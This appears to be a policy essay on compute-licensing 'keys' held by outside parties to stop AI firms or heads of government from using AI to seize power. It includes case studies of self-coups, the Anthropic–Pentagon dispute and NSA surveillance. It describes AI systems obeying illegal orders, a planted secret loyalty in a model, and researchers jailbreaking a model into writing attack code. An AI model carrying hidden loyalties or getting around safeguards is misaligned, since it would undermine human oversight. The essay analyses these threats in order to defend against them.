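Forethought gives an example of how the replacement might happen without anyone planning a coup. A company builds an AI system to take over from its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical orders, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity, so the system refuses only illegal ones. The company's leaders could later tell the system to put a secret loyalty into the next model, and it would comply if no law forbade that.

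### What an outside holder adds

One outsider whom the chief executive can't replace is enough to make a useful approval rule possible again. But that outsider must hold a veto, so the company depends on one organization to answer every request.

Having several outside keyholders allows more choice. The table uses the earlier example of three holders, each unreachable one day in a hundred, and adds a 10% chance that each gives in to the chief executive. Both figures are invented and apply to each holder independently.

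| Outside approvals required | Chance the chief executive gets enough | Chance that unreachable holders block a license |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Requiring two of the three looks like a good compromise on these numbers, but real outsiders differ in what they can stop and what they know.

A cloud company runs the machines, so it could see an unusual surge in a customer's use and cut it off. But it has little insight into what the computing is for, and an AI company with its own data center, as xAI has in Memphis, may not need a cloud company. A cloud company's key is also weaker when a lab uses several clouds. Anthropic, for example, offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each company's key covered only its own machines, a lab's chief executive could run the job with whichever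 was most willing to approve it.

The chip company's key could cover chips in every data center, including the lab's own. But the chip company normally knows even less about what the chips are doing, so it would need information from someone else to know when to refuse.

An outside auditor is more likely to understand the request. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on non-public material to assess Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research, and concludes that the report did not adequately support it. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can publish such criticism, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. With a compute key, a reviewer who objected could refuse to approve the job. But the auditor would then be partly responsible for running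 the company, and might find it harder to publish an honest review of a job it had approved.

All these outsiders depend on what the firm tells them. In a follow-up letter about security incidents at Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully explained which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered. A keyholder would have more leverage than a member of Congress writing a letter, because it could decline to sign until it got an answer.

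### Suppliers that also invest in the firm

Cloud and chip companies are legally separate from the AI companies they supply, but often own stakes in them. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced terms that gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic.

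Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a useful test of independence. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the people doing the review or anyone above them in the organization, and these people also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would fail this test as keyholders for Anthropic.

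Investors can still be useful keyholders. Anthropic's chief executive can't dismiss a manager at Amazon, so Amazon's investment in Anthropic affects the manager's willingness to refuse more than the chief executive's power over the manager. Investors could also lose heavily if a plot failed. But Microsoft's offer to hire Altman in 2023 shows that an investor may side with a chief executive it trusts, even against the board with formal authority over the executive. If Microsoft had held the only outside key at the time, OpenAI's directors could hardly have counted on it.

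The outsiders can also have financial ties to each other. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. If those two held separate keys, someone who pressured Nvidia might get both signatures, and the 2.8% in the table would be much too low. At least one of the required approvals should probably come from an organization with no stake in the AI firm and no large contract with it.

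### The eighteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The host government is arguably the hardest keyholder for a chief executive to control, because it can enforce its decisions by law. It used that power against Anthropic in June 2026 without relying on a lock in the chips.

Anthropic had just released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On June 12, it received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't reliably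 check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and access returned the next day.

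This is good evidence that an outsider can, within hours, stop a leading AI company from serving its customers. It is also mildly encouraging about suppliers as keyholders, since Amazon's researchers found and documented the weakness even though Amazon was an investor. The evidence on knowledge is less reassuring. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Without one, officials could use the same power to coerce a firm.

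A government may also come to depend on the company it is supposed to check. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, warns that a company with a large enough lead could leave the police and armed forces entirely dependent on its systems. If officials used those systems to vet the company's requests for compute, they would be relying on advice from the company itself. The blog argues for a third party to verify that AI companies comply with safeguards.

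The Fable 5 order would have been a poor defense against a plot by the company's leaders, because its terms covered only foreign nationals. American executives and engineers could have kept using the models inside the company while every customer was cut off. To stop them, an outside key would have to cover the company's internal jobs, which customers never see and which a chief executive can most easily hide.

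## Keys against a head of government who seizes unlawful power

The officials who cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 worked for the president. If a president tries to seize power, a key held by those officials protects nobody. The president doesn't employ the other possible keyholders inside the country, which are companies, auditors, courts and legislators, but can put pressure on all of them.

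### What counts as a self-coup

Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, defines self-coups as rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting national leaders, who weaken the institutions that check them to keep or extend their authority. A leader who uses valid laws to fill the courts with allies over ten years might end up equally powerful, but Goldsmith treats gradual takeovers as a separate category. Keyholders would find a gradual takeover much harder to stop, because they would not have a clear reason to refuse on any single day.

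Researchers disagree about which cases to count. Zhu counts only leaders who try to stay in office longer. John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped build the Colpus dataset of coups, also include leaders who want more power during their term. In Asia Times, they count Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 US election result as an attempt. Goldsmith found large discrepancies between eight datasets, combined them with original research, and verified 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, or about two a year worldwide.

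About half of ordinary coups fail, according to Timoneda, who uses the Colpus data. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts since 1945, a success rate of 54%. Self-coups probably succeed more often, because the leader already commands the police and army. For example, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed parliament in July 2021 and was still in power more than three years later.

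### Four steps and the compute each would need

A self-coup usually begins with a claimed emergency. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, he cited a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces", as Chin and Wright recount. AI could draft such a decree, find legal arguments for it and produce false evidence. These tasks would use too little compute for keyholders to notice.

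Next, the leader gives orders to soldiers, police and civil servants, and needs enough of them to obey. AI could help the leader most here by replacing the people who might refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has made clear which takes priority, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. Keyholders could have refused to approve the robots' training, but might have no control over them by the day of the coup.

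The leader must then neutralize the legislature and the courts. Yoon's decree banned all activity by the National Assembly and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. AI could locate legislators before they gathered and pick out protest organizers from millions of private messages. If 50 million people each produced 5,000 tokens of text a day, and one chip could read 10,000 tokens a second (both rough guesses), about 290 chips could read everything, and a lock that applied only to very large jobs would not stop them.

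Making the seizure of power permanent takes much longer and probably needs the most compute. The leader has to keep the country running while officials resign and workers strike. Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes ineffective and later replace even the people who supported the coup. An AI workforce on that scale would need compute for months, and keyholders could refuse to approve it at each renewal.

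### Three attempts in Peru and South Korea

Three self-coups by elected presidents show how quickly the first steps can succeed or fail.

| | Peru, April 1992 | Peru, December 2022 | South Korea, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Alberto Fujimori | Pedro Castillo | Yoon Suk Yeol |
| Armed forces | Supported him | Publicly refused | Sent troops, but some officers held back |
| Legislature | Soldiers closed it | Removed him by 101 votes to 6 | Voted to end martial law |
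| Time until the outcome was fairly clear | Overnight | About 2 hours | About 6 hours |
| Later court outcomes | 25 years in prison (2009), for killings and kidnappings | 11 years and 5 months (2025), for conspiracy to commit rebellion | 7 years, final (2026), and a life sentence for rebellion, under appeal in July 2026 |

Fujimori announced on television late on a Sunday that he was dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts. Troops were already in position, and military commanders declared their support. Legislators who tried to keep meeting had no armed support. Fujimori stayed in power for another eight years, so the 2009 sentence came too late to protect Congress.

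Castillo made a similar announcement thirty years later, hours before Congress was due to vote on removing him. Ministers resigned, the armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support him, and Congress brought its vote forward. Police arrested him as he tried to reach the Mexican embassy.

Yoon came closer to succeeding. He declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers got through and voted to end martial law just after 1:00 a.m., as *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* recounts. Yoon said at about 4:30 a.m. that he would withdraw the order. Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, later testified that he had not acted on a request to help locate politicians for arrest. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he had told a follow-up unit to wait at a bridge instead of continuing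 to the Assembly.

The armed forces' behavior seems to explain most of the difference between these outcomes. Public opinion also mattered, since Fujimori's move was popular and Castillo had few allies left. GIGA, a German research institute, reports a scholarly consensus that a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces. Compute keyholders would therefore matter most in a country where AI had already taken over much of the work of people like Hong and Cho.

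### Why early, visible refusals matter

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a military coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Singh studied coup attempts in Ghana in detail and interviewed many of the people involved. In Singh's account, most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters seize the broadcasting station because if they announce that they have already won, other officers may side with them, and the coup can then succeed.

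Singh's theory is about soldiers who overthrow a government, but it seems to apply well to self-coups. A president starts with a large advantage, since everyone is used to obeying the office and broadcasters will carry a president's speech. Castillo gave his speech, but the military's public refusal to support him soon gave everyone else reason to expect him to lose.

Suppose ten officials receive an unlawful order. The first will refuse after seeing one refusal, the second after seeing two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see ten. None will refuse first, so all ten obey. But if a court publicly declines to renew the government's compute license, the first official has seen one refusal and also refuses. The second has then seen two and refuses, and so on until all ten have refused.

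However, if the president has replaced the third official with an obedient AI system, only the first two refuse, because the fourth is waiting for one more refusal. Automation can therefore protect a plot well before it replaces most of the staff.

Keyholders therefore also need to refuse in public. If a judge quietly fails to sign and the government blames the outage on a technical fault, nobody else learns that a court has objected. A public record of every request, signature and lapse would help, and it should be hosted where the government can't shut it down.

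Keyholders would have one advantage here that they lack against a chief executive. Soldiers around the parliament building would be reason enough to stop signing, so keyholders wouldn't need to work out what a suspicious computing job was for.

### The president's levers over each keyholder

A president can silence some keyholders without being able to make them sign, and the difference matters a great deal.

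| Keyholder | President's main lever | Could it produce a signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a regulator | Dismissal | Yes, from a loyal replacement |
| Officer of an AI company | Prosecution | Yes, if the officer gives in or the company appoints someone else |
| Cloud or chip company | Emergency economic powers and government contracts | Probably, if the company obeys or wants to keep its contracts |
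| Outside auditor | Secrecy order | Not directly, but it could stop the auditor from warning others |
| Judge | Arrest or replacement | Replacement could, but arrest alone might not |
| Legislators | Arrest or closing the chamber | Only if enough of them sign under threat |

Dismissal is the easiest form of pressure to use, because it is often legal and looks routine. A president who replaces a regulator a year before a self-coup may attract little attention. Prosecution is slower, but the investigation may frighten a company officer long before any trial. Money may work better than dismissal or prosecution against a large company.

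Emergency economic powers could be especially effective against the chip company. Under the Defense Production Act, a US president can require companies to give priority to government orders. It is unclear whether this power extends to making a company sign firmware. If it does, and only the chip company's signature is needed, the president could bypass every other keyholder by compelling that one company.

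Secrecy orders are easy to overlook because they leave the keyholder in control of the key. In the United States, the FBI can demand customer records from a phone company and forbid it to tell anyone. An auditor under a similar order could still refuse to sign but could not publicly explain why, which by Singh's reasoning would remove much of the refusal's value.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

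In 2026, the US government put pressure on Anthropic in a contract dispute. The company had refused to let the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Either could be useful in a self-coup, though no court found that the administration was planning one.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production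 Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the final day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Some agencies blocked Claude immediately. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

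Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The California court suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It also noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

The other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a separate designation under a different law. It refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

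Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained what threats it meant. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

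The dispute shows that a company can keep refusing under severe pressure, but Anthropic's refusal blocked only its own product. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A key would avoid this weakness if it were built into nearly all advanced chips, but not if it covered only one company's models.

Anthropic's refusal also had no technical effect. The company's limits existed only in a contract, and it could not see how the department used Claude or change or shut down a deployed model. Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep providing the service for up to six months while the department found a replacement. With a compute key, Anthropic could have let the license expire.

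A real key would have strengthened the government's case against Anthropic. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and an internal memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of one. The California court rejected the government's position partly because Anthropic had no way to do this. A company with a real key could not make that argument. If designers want keyholders to be able to block a government's computing, they need a law that expressly allows it. Even then, a company that sells to the government seems a poor choice of keyholder, because the government can easily threaten its business.

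### Courts that withhold a signature

When a court rules against a president, it usually needs the executive branch to carry out the ruling. On December 31, 2024, a South Korean court issued a warrant to detain President Yoon. His guards resisted, and investigators could not detain him until January 15. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that using the guards this way was one of the offenses behind Yoon's seven-year sentence.

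The best argument for giving courts a compute key is that it would let them act without anyone's help. If a court's signature is necessary, the judges only have to withhold it. They don't have to send police or persuade a general to obey them.

Courts are often slow, though. In the Anthropic dispute, the California court took 17 days to suspend the measures, and the appeals court took 28 days to deny an emergency request, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By comparison, Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours. Under a lock that fails closed, a slow court would delay the president's computing rather than the remedy, but nobody would accept a four-week wait for every ordinary job. Courts would be better suited to signing regular, short-term renewals for all of the government's large-scale computing, with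 other keyholders reviewing individual jobs.

A judge may also be unwilling to refuse during an emergency. When the appeals court denied Anthropic's request, it weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict." That reasoning may be sound in a contract dispute, but a president attempting a self-coup would make the same argument.

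The closest American precedent is probably the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges must approve some kinds of national security surveillance in advance. The chief justice assigns them from existing federal judges, so the president can't dismiss them. But they usually hear only from the government, and they have approved nearly all of its applications. A court that ruled on requests for compute would probably also approve nearly all of them unless someone had the job of arguing against each one.

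A president can also replace the judges. After his self-coup, Fujimori dismissed many of them, including Supreme Court justices. To guard against this, designers could divide a court's key among several judges and delay the transfer of any judge's share to a successor. Some judges could hold their shares outside the capital. These measures would not help if the president had spent years appointing sympathetic judges before the coup.

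### Legislatures and their numbers

Legislators are harder to capture than judges because there are many more of them. South Korea's National Assembly has 300 members, and the country's constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of them demands it. On the night of Yoon's attempt, the soldiers only had to prevent a majority of 151 from meeting and voting, but they failed and 190 members voted.

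A compute license that needed the legislature's approval would give the president the opposite problem. Suppose each member held a share of the legislature's key and any 151 of them could renew the license. Locking the members out of the building would then leave the president without a renewal. To get one, the president would have to find 151 members and make them all sign, which is much harder than locking them out.

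Legislatures have long used similar renewals to control armies. From 1689, England's parliament passed Mutiny Acts, usually for a year at a time, that allowed the Crown to maintain discipline in a standing army. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. A president might find a way to spend money without Congress's approval, but running chips without a required signature would be harder.

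This protection depends heavily on who controls the legislature. Yoon faced an opposition majority. If the president's party instead holds 160 of 300 seats and votes together, the opposition cannot stop a renewal that needs only a majority. Requiring 200 signatures would let the opposition block it, but would also let any 101 members shut down computing over an unrelated quarrel by withholding their signatures.

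US law adds another difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress can't overturn an executive decision by itself. An authorization that expires unless Congress passes a new law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The president could veto the new law, but that wouldn't help a plotter, because the chips would be left without permission to run.

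### Why expiring licenses survive a coup better than stop buttons

With a stop button, which might seem simpler than a license, the chips would run until a keyholder sent a signed command to stop. A president could keep them running by arresting the keyholder or cutting the network connection.

If the license needs active renewal, the same arrest hurts the president, because a detained judge can't sign. The president must then get every missing signature through threats, theft or a compliant replacement.

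To estimate roughly how much this could matter, we can assume that the president has an 80% chance of silencing each of three keyholders but only a 30% chance of making each one sign. These percentages are guesses, and they treat each keyholder's outcome as independent of the others'.

| Design | Chance the president keeps the chips running |
|---|---|
| Any one of three can press a stop button | 51% |
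| Any two of three must renew the license | 22% |
| All three must renew the license | 3% |

The advantage depends entirely on the assumption that it's easier to silence people than to make them sign. If a holder's key sits in an office safe and needs only a four-digit code, soldiers could probably get a signature as easily as they could arrest the holder. Keys therefore need protection against theft, especially once troops are inside the data center.

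Refusing to renew licenses also takes time to stop the chips. A president would naturally act just after a renewal. With a seven-day license, the chips would then keep running for a week, while Castillo's attempt lasted two hours and Yoon's six. Designers could stagger the expiry dates so that one-seventh of the chips need renewal each day. The president would then lose about 4% of them in the first six hours and half in three and a half days.

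That wouldn't stop the initial seizure, but it could make the new regime much harder to sustain. Fujimori held elections for a replacement congress 33 weeks after he closed the old one. A president who depended on AI workers for that long would need 33 weekly renewals. Adding a stop button to the license would also let keyholders act in the first few hours, provided the button could only stop the chips and never extend their permission.

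### Could keyholders disable a lawful government?

A country under attack might need AI to defend its power grid when its keyholders are dead, unreachable or wrongly convinced that the president is plotting to seize power. The department had a similar worry about losing Claude during a military operation, even though Anthropic had no ability to cause such a loss.

Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. If a country has ten real emergencies for every attempted self-coup, and keyholders wrongly refuse in one emergency out of ten, they will obstruct a lawful government as often as they face an unlawful one. The keys could still be worth having if most wrongful refusals lose a day's computing and a successful coup would end a democracy, but they would do far more harm than good if one wrongful refusal lost a war.

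As a compromise, the president could extend all licenses once for seven days without anyone's approval, but would have to announce it publicly and get the legislature's agreement to do it again. This would cover most sudden disasters, and deputies in different places could sign if an attack had killed the usual keyholders. But it would also give a president plotting a self-coup a week of compute without the keyholders' approval, longer than Yoon's or Castillo's attempt lasted, so the lock would protect mainly against making a self-coup permanent.

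Designers could also exempt some systems. Probably no government would accept outside control over the computers that run its air defenses, and it would be right to worry that an enemy could block their license. An exemption could cover a fixed number of chips in named military facilities, with inspectors checking that nobody used them for anything else. But as the surveillance example suggests, a few hundred exempt chips might be enough to read a whole country's messages, so the exemption would also need to limit which models those chips could run.

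## When the AI firm and its government act together

An AI firm and its government can hide a job from everyone else far better together than either can alone. The firm has the models and the staff who run them. The government can declare the work lawful, classify it, and send police after anyone who interferes. The defenses against a chief executive or a president acting alone relied partly on the company and the government checking each other, which neither will do if both want the job to run.

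Suppose an outside auditor holds a key and receives a request marked as classified defense work. The auditor can't read the details without a security clearance, which the government grants and can withdraw. The engineers who could explain the job would commit a crime by doing so. The auditor could ask the regulator whether the request is legitimate, but the regulator is part of the same government and would say that it is.

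Designers could easily underestimate how often a firm and its government might plot together. Suppose the firm's leaders and the head of government each have a 5% chance of plotting (an invented figure). If they decide independently, both plot in about one case in 400. If a plotter on either side can also recruit the other side one time in five, both plot in about one case in 47.

The covering condition requires that no corruptible group and withholding group together include every holder. When the firm and its government belong to one corruptible group, this condition means that only holders outside the firm and the government can stop misuse. Those holders can also block every other use by refusing together.

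### The telephone companies after 2001

The United States has already had a long, secret collaboration of this kind. On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to conduct surveillance inside the country without the court orders that a 1978 law normally required. The agency collected international calls and emails that it linked to terrorism, as well as records of who had contacted whom for a far larger number of people.

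The NSA needed the telephone companies because they owned the cables and switches. The government told them in letters that the president had authorized the work and the attorney general considered it lawful. AT&T's cooperation is the best documented because Mark Klein, one of its technicians, came forward in 2006 with company papers. The papers described equipment that copied internet traffic into a locked room in a San Francisco building.

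According to his lawyer, Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked in late 2001 whether the government had a warrant for the customer records it wanted, and refused the request when he learned that it had none and didn't want to seek one. Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had first approached Qwest in February 2001, before the September 11 attacks, and had punished the company by withholding contracts. Nobody has publicly confirmed this claim, which he made while defending himself against insider-trading charges on which a jury convicted him. Qwest's refusal kept its customers' records out of the program but did not stop the program, which ran on other companies' networks.

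The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which should have been asked to approve much of this surveillance, didn't know about it at first. The government told the court's presiding judge in January 2002 and the next presiding judge a few months later, but it told the other judges only after the press had revealed the program. Few members of Congress were briefed. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president by hand in July 2003 that he couldn't evaluate the program because the secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his own staff.

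The program had something like an expiring license. The president had to renew it about every 45 days, on a form that the attorney general also signed to certify that the program was legal. In March 2004, James Comey, acting for the hospitalized attorney general, refused to sign. The White House replaced the attorney general's signature line with one for the president's own lawyer, and the program continued. The president agreed to changes only after Comey and other officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The NSA then stopped collecting internet records in bulk, but resumed about four months later with the secret court's approval.

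The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, more than four years after it began and after Bush had renewed it more than 30 times. The newspaper had held the story for over a year at the government's request. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies, but a 2008 law required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received one of the government's letters. Bulk collection of telephone records continued, under court orders, until 2015.

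This is discouraging for detection. None of the companies, judges or legislators who knew about the program exposed it. The public learned of it from individual officials and one technician, who came forward at their own risk. An outside keyholder would have needed a similar source, and would have had to act on that information while the government said that a refusal could let terrorists kill thousands of people.

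The 2008 law also weakens the argument that engineers will refuse to disable a lock because they fear prosecution. A government that wants their help can promise them immunity, and this law gave the companies immunity for work they had already done.

The case differs from a power grab in important ways. As far as is publicly known, Bush did not use the program to stay in office. The 2004 election went ahead while most of the program was still secret, and he left when his second term ended. The companies also had reason to think they were helping prevent another attack, and more of them might have refused if asked to spy on members of Congress. A power grab would probably become obvious in much less than four years, since soldiers would surround a parliament or officials would ignore a court. But the preparations for one could look much like this program, and Comey's experience suggests that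 a host government that controls the form can replace a reluctant signer within a day.

### What the White House accord and the defense contracts add

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

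The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

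These auditors could usefully become the best-informed outsiders in the industry, but the company hires them, they report to its board, and the accord gives them no power to stop a computing job. The dangers the accord names include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Those priorities are reasonable after a year of such break-ins, but a company could meet every commitment in the accord while helping a president seize power.

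The officials who deal with the companies have other interests in AI. Stan reports that the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, and that Emil Michael is one of its vice chairs. Michael is also the Pentagon's technology chief, so he helps oversee the companies' safety promises while working for one of their most important customers.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces, with uses from logistics to "warfighting." These prototypes became the basis of tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so the public can't see much of what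 the collaboration involves.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates." A military planner has ordinary reasons to want this, since a model that won't discuss weapons isn't much help. But minimizing refusals would also weaken one of the few checks that doesn't have to be carried out by staff at the firm or in the government.

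A firm and a government that wanted to collude would already have the classified networks, the engineers with security clearances and the contracts. This doesn't show that anyone is plotting, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the two sides can have serious disputes.

### One national AI project

Some people would bring the firms and the government even closer through nationalization. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. On this view, a public project would at least answer to elected officials, while a chief executive answers mainly to investors. It might also be easier to put a lock on one government project than to persuade several companies to accept one.

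*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, opposes central control or ownership of AI and points out that every major information technology has prompted similar calls for control. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Manhattan Project is also a poor model for oversight. Harry Truman dropped a Senate inquiry into its spending in 1943 at the secretary of war's request, and learned what the project was for only after he became president.

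Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if there is only one frontier project. It advises governments to avoid centralization unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to make any centralized project coup-proof. In the earlier example of five keyholders, nationalization would put both of the lab's officers and the executive agency under one president, who could then satisfy a three-of-five rule without needing a private firm or any other keyholder to agree.

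The best version of a central project would probably include other countries from the start. Belfield has proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to carry out the largest training runs. Allied staff working inside the project would learn far more than an allied ministry reading license requests, unless the Americans moved the sensitive work elsewhere.

### Keyholders outside both the firm and the government

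Courts and legislatures might still refuse, but the president can pressure them and the firm can now help keep them uninformed. The table compares four other kinds of keyholder, though its judgments are rough because none of the four has ever held a compute key.

| Keyholder | Source of independence | Likely knowledge | Speed of refusal | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied state | Its own government and its role in making chips | Intelligence reports, but few details of the job | Hours, if one minister can decide | Trade threats and loss of military protection |
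| International staff | Many nationalities and an employer outside the host country | Good, if inspectors work on site | Hours for a duty officer, months if member states must vote | Funding cuts, dismissal and sanctions |
| Rival AI firm | Competing owners | Understands the technology but can't see its competitor's secrets | Hours | Government contracts |
| Randomly chosen citizens | Nobody appoints them | Only what others explain to them | Hours if already meeting, otherwise days | Threats and public opinion |

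**Allied states** have the most leverage, because they make things the host needs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the essential equipment and memory. Taiwan makes most of the chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. But an embargo would reduce the supply of new chips while leaving installed ones running. A compute key would affect installed chips at the next renewal, so allies' control of the supply chain is more useful for punishing a host that removes the key.

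The host government can also put pressure on foreign keyholders. After American lobbying, the Dutch government held back ASML's license to export its most advanced machine to China. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, and they might find it very hard to shut down American data centers on a suspicion. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a bloc of smaller states could act as one approver. The host would find it harder to single out one member for punishment, but the bloc would take longer to decide.

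An ally might also be part of the collaboration. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA and Britain's signals intelligence agency worked closely together and shared much of what they collected. Even an honest ally could struggle to learn what it was licensing. For example, when the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the order would have covered any allied official who wanted to test the model.

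**International staff** could know much more than an ally's ministers. Aarne and Petrie describe a body that oversees the factories making the chips' guarantee processors, with cameras and perhaps one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. If this body posted similar staff in data centers, they could see whether workers were moving chips, and might notice when a routine job became secret.

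But powerful members can get such officials removed. In April 2002, the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful 15 months later, by which time his successor had long been in office.

Sanctions can disrupt an international body faster than a vote can. The United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in February 2025, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court. Whatever happened with the account, an international keyholder that stored its signing key with an American cloud company would give both that company and the US government a way to interfere if they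 plotted together.

**Rival firms** would understand a request better than anyone else outside the company. Their engineers could probably tell from the number of chips and the type of model when a job described as "routine testing" was something else. But a rival would benefit from delaying even harmless jobs, and no firm would willingly show its competitors the details.

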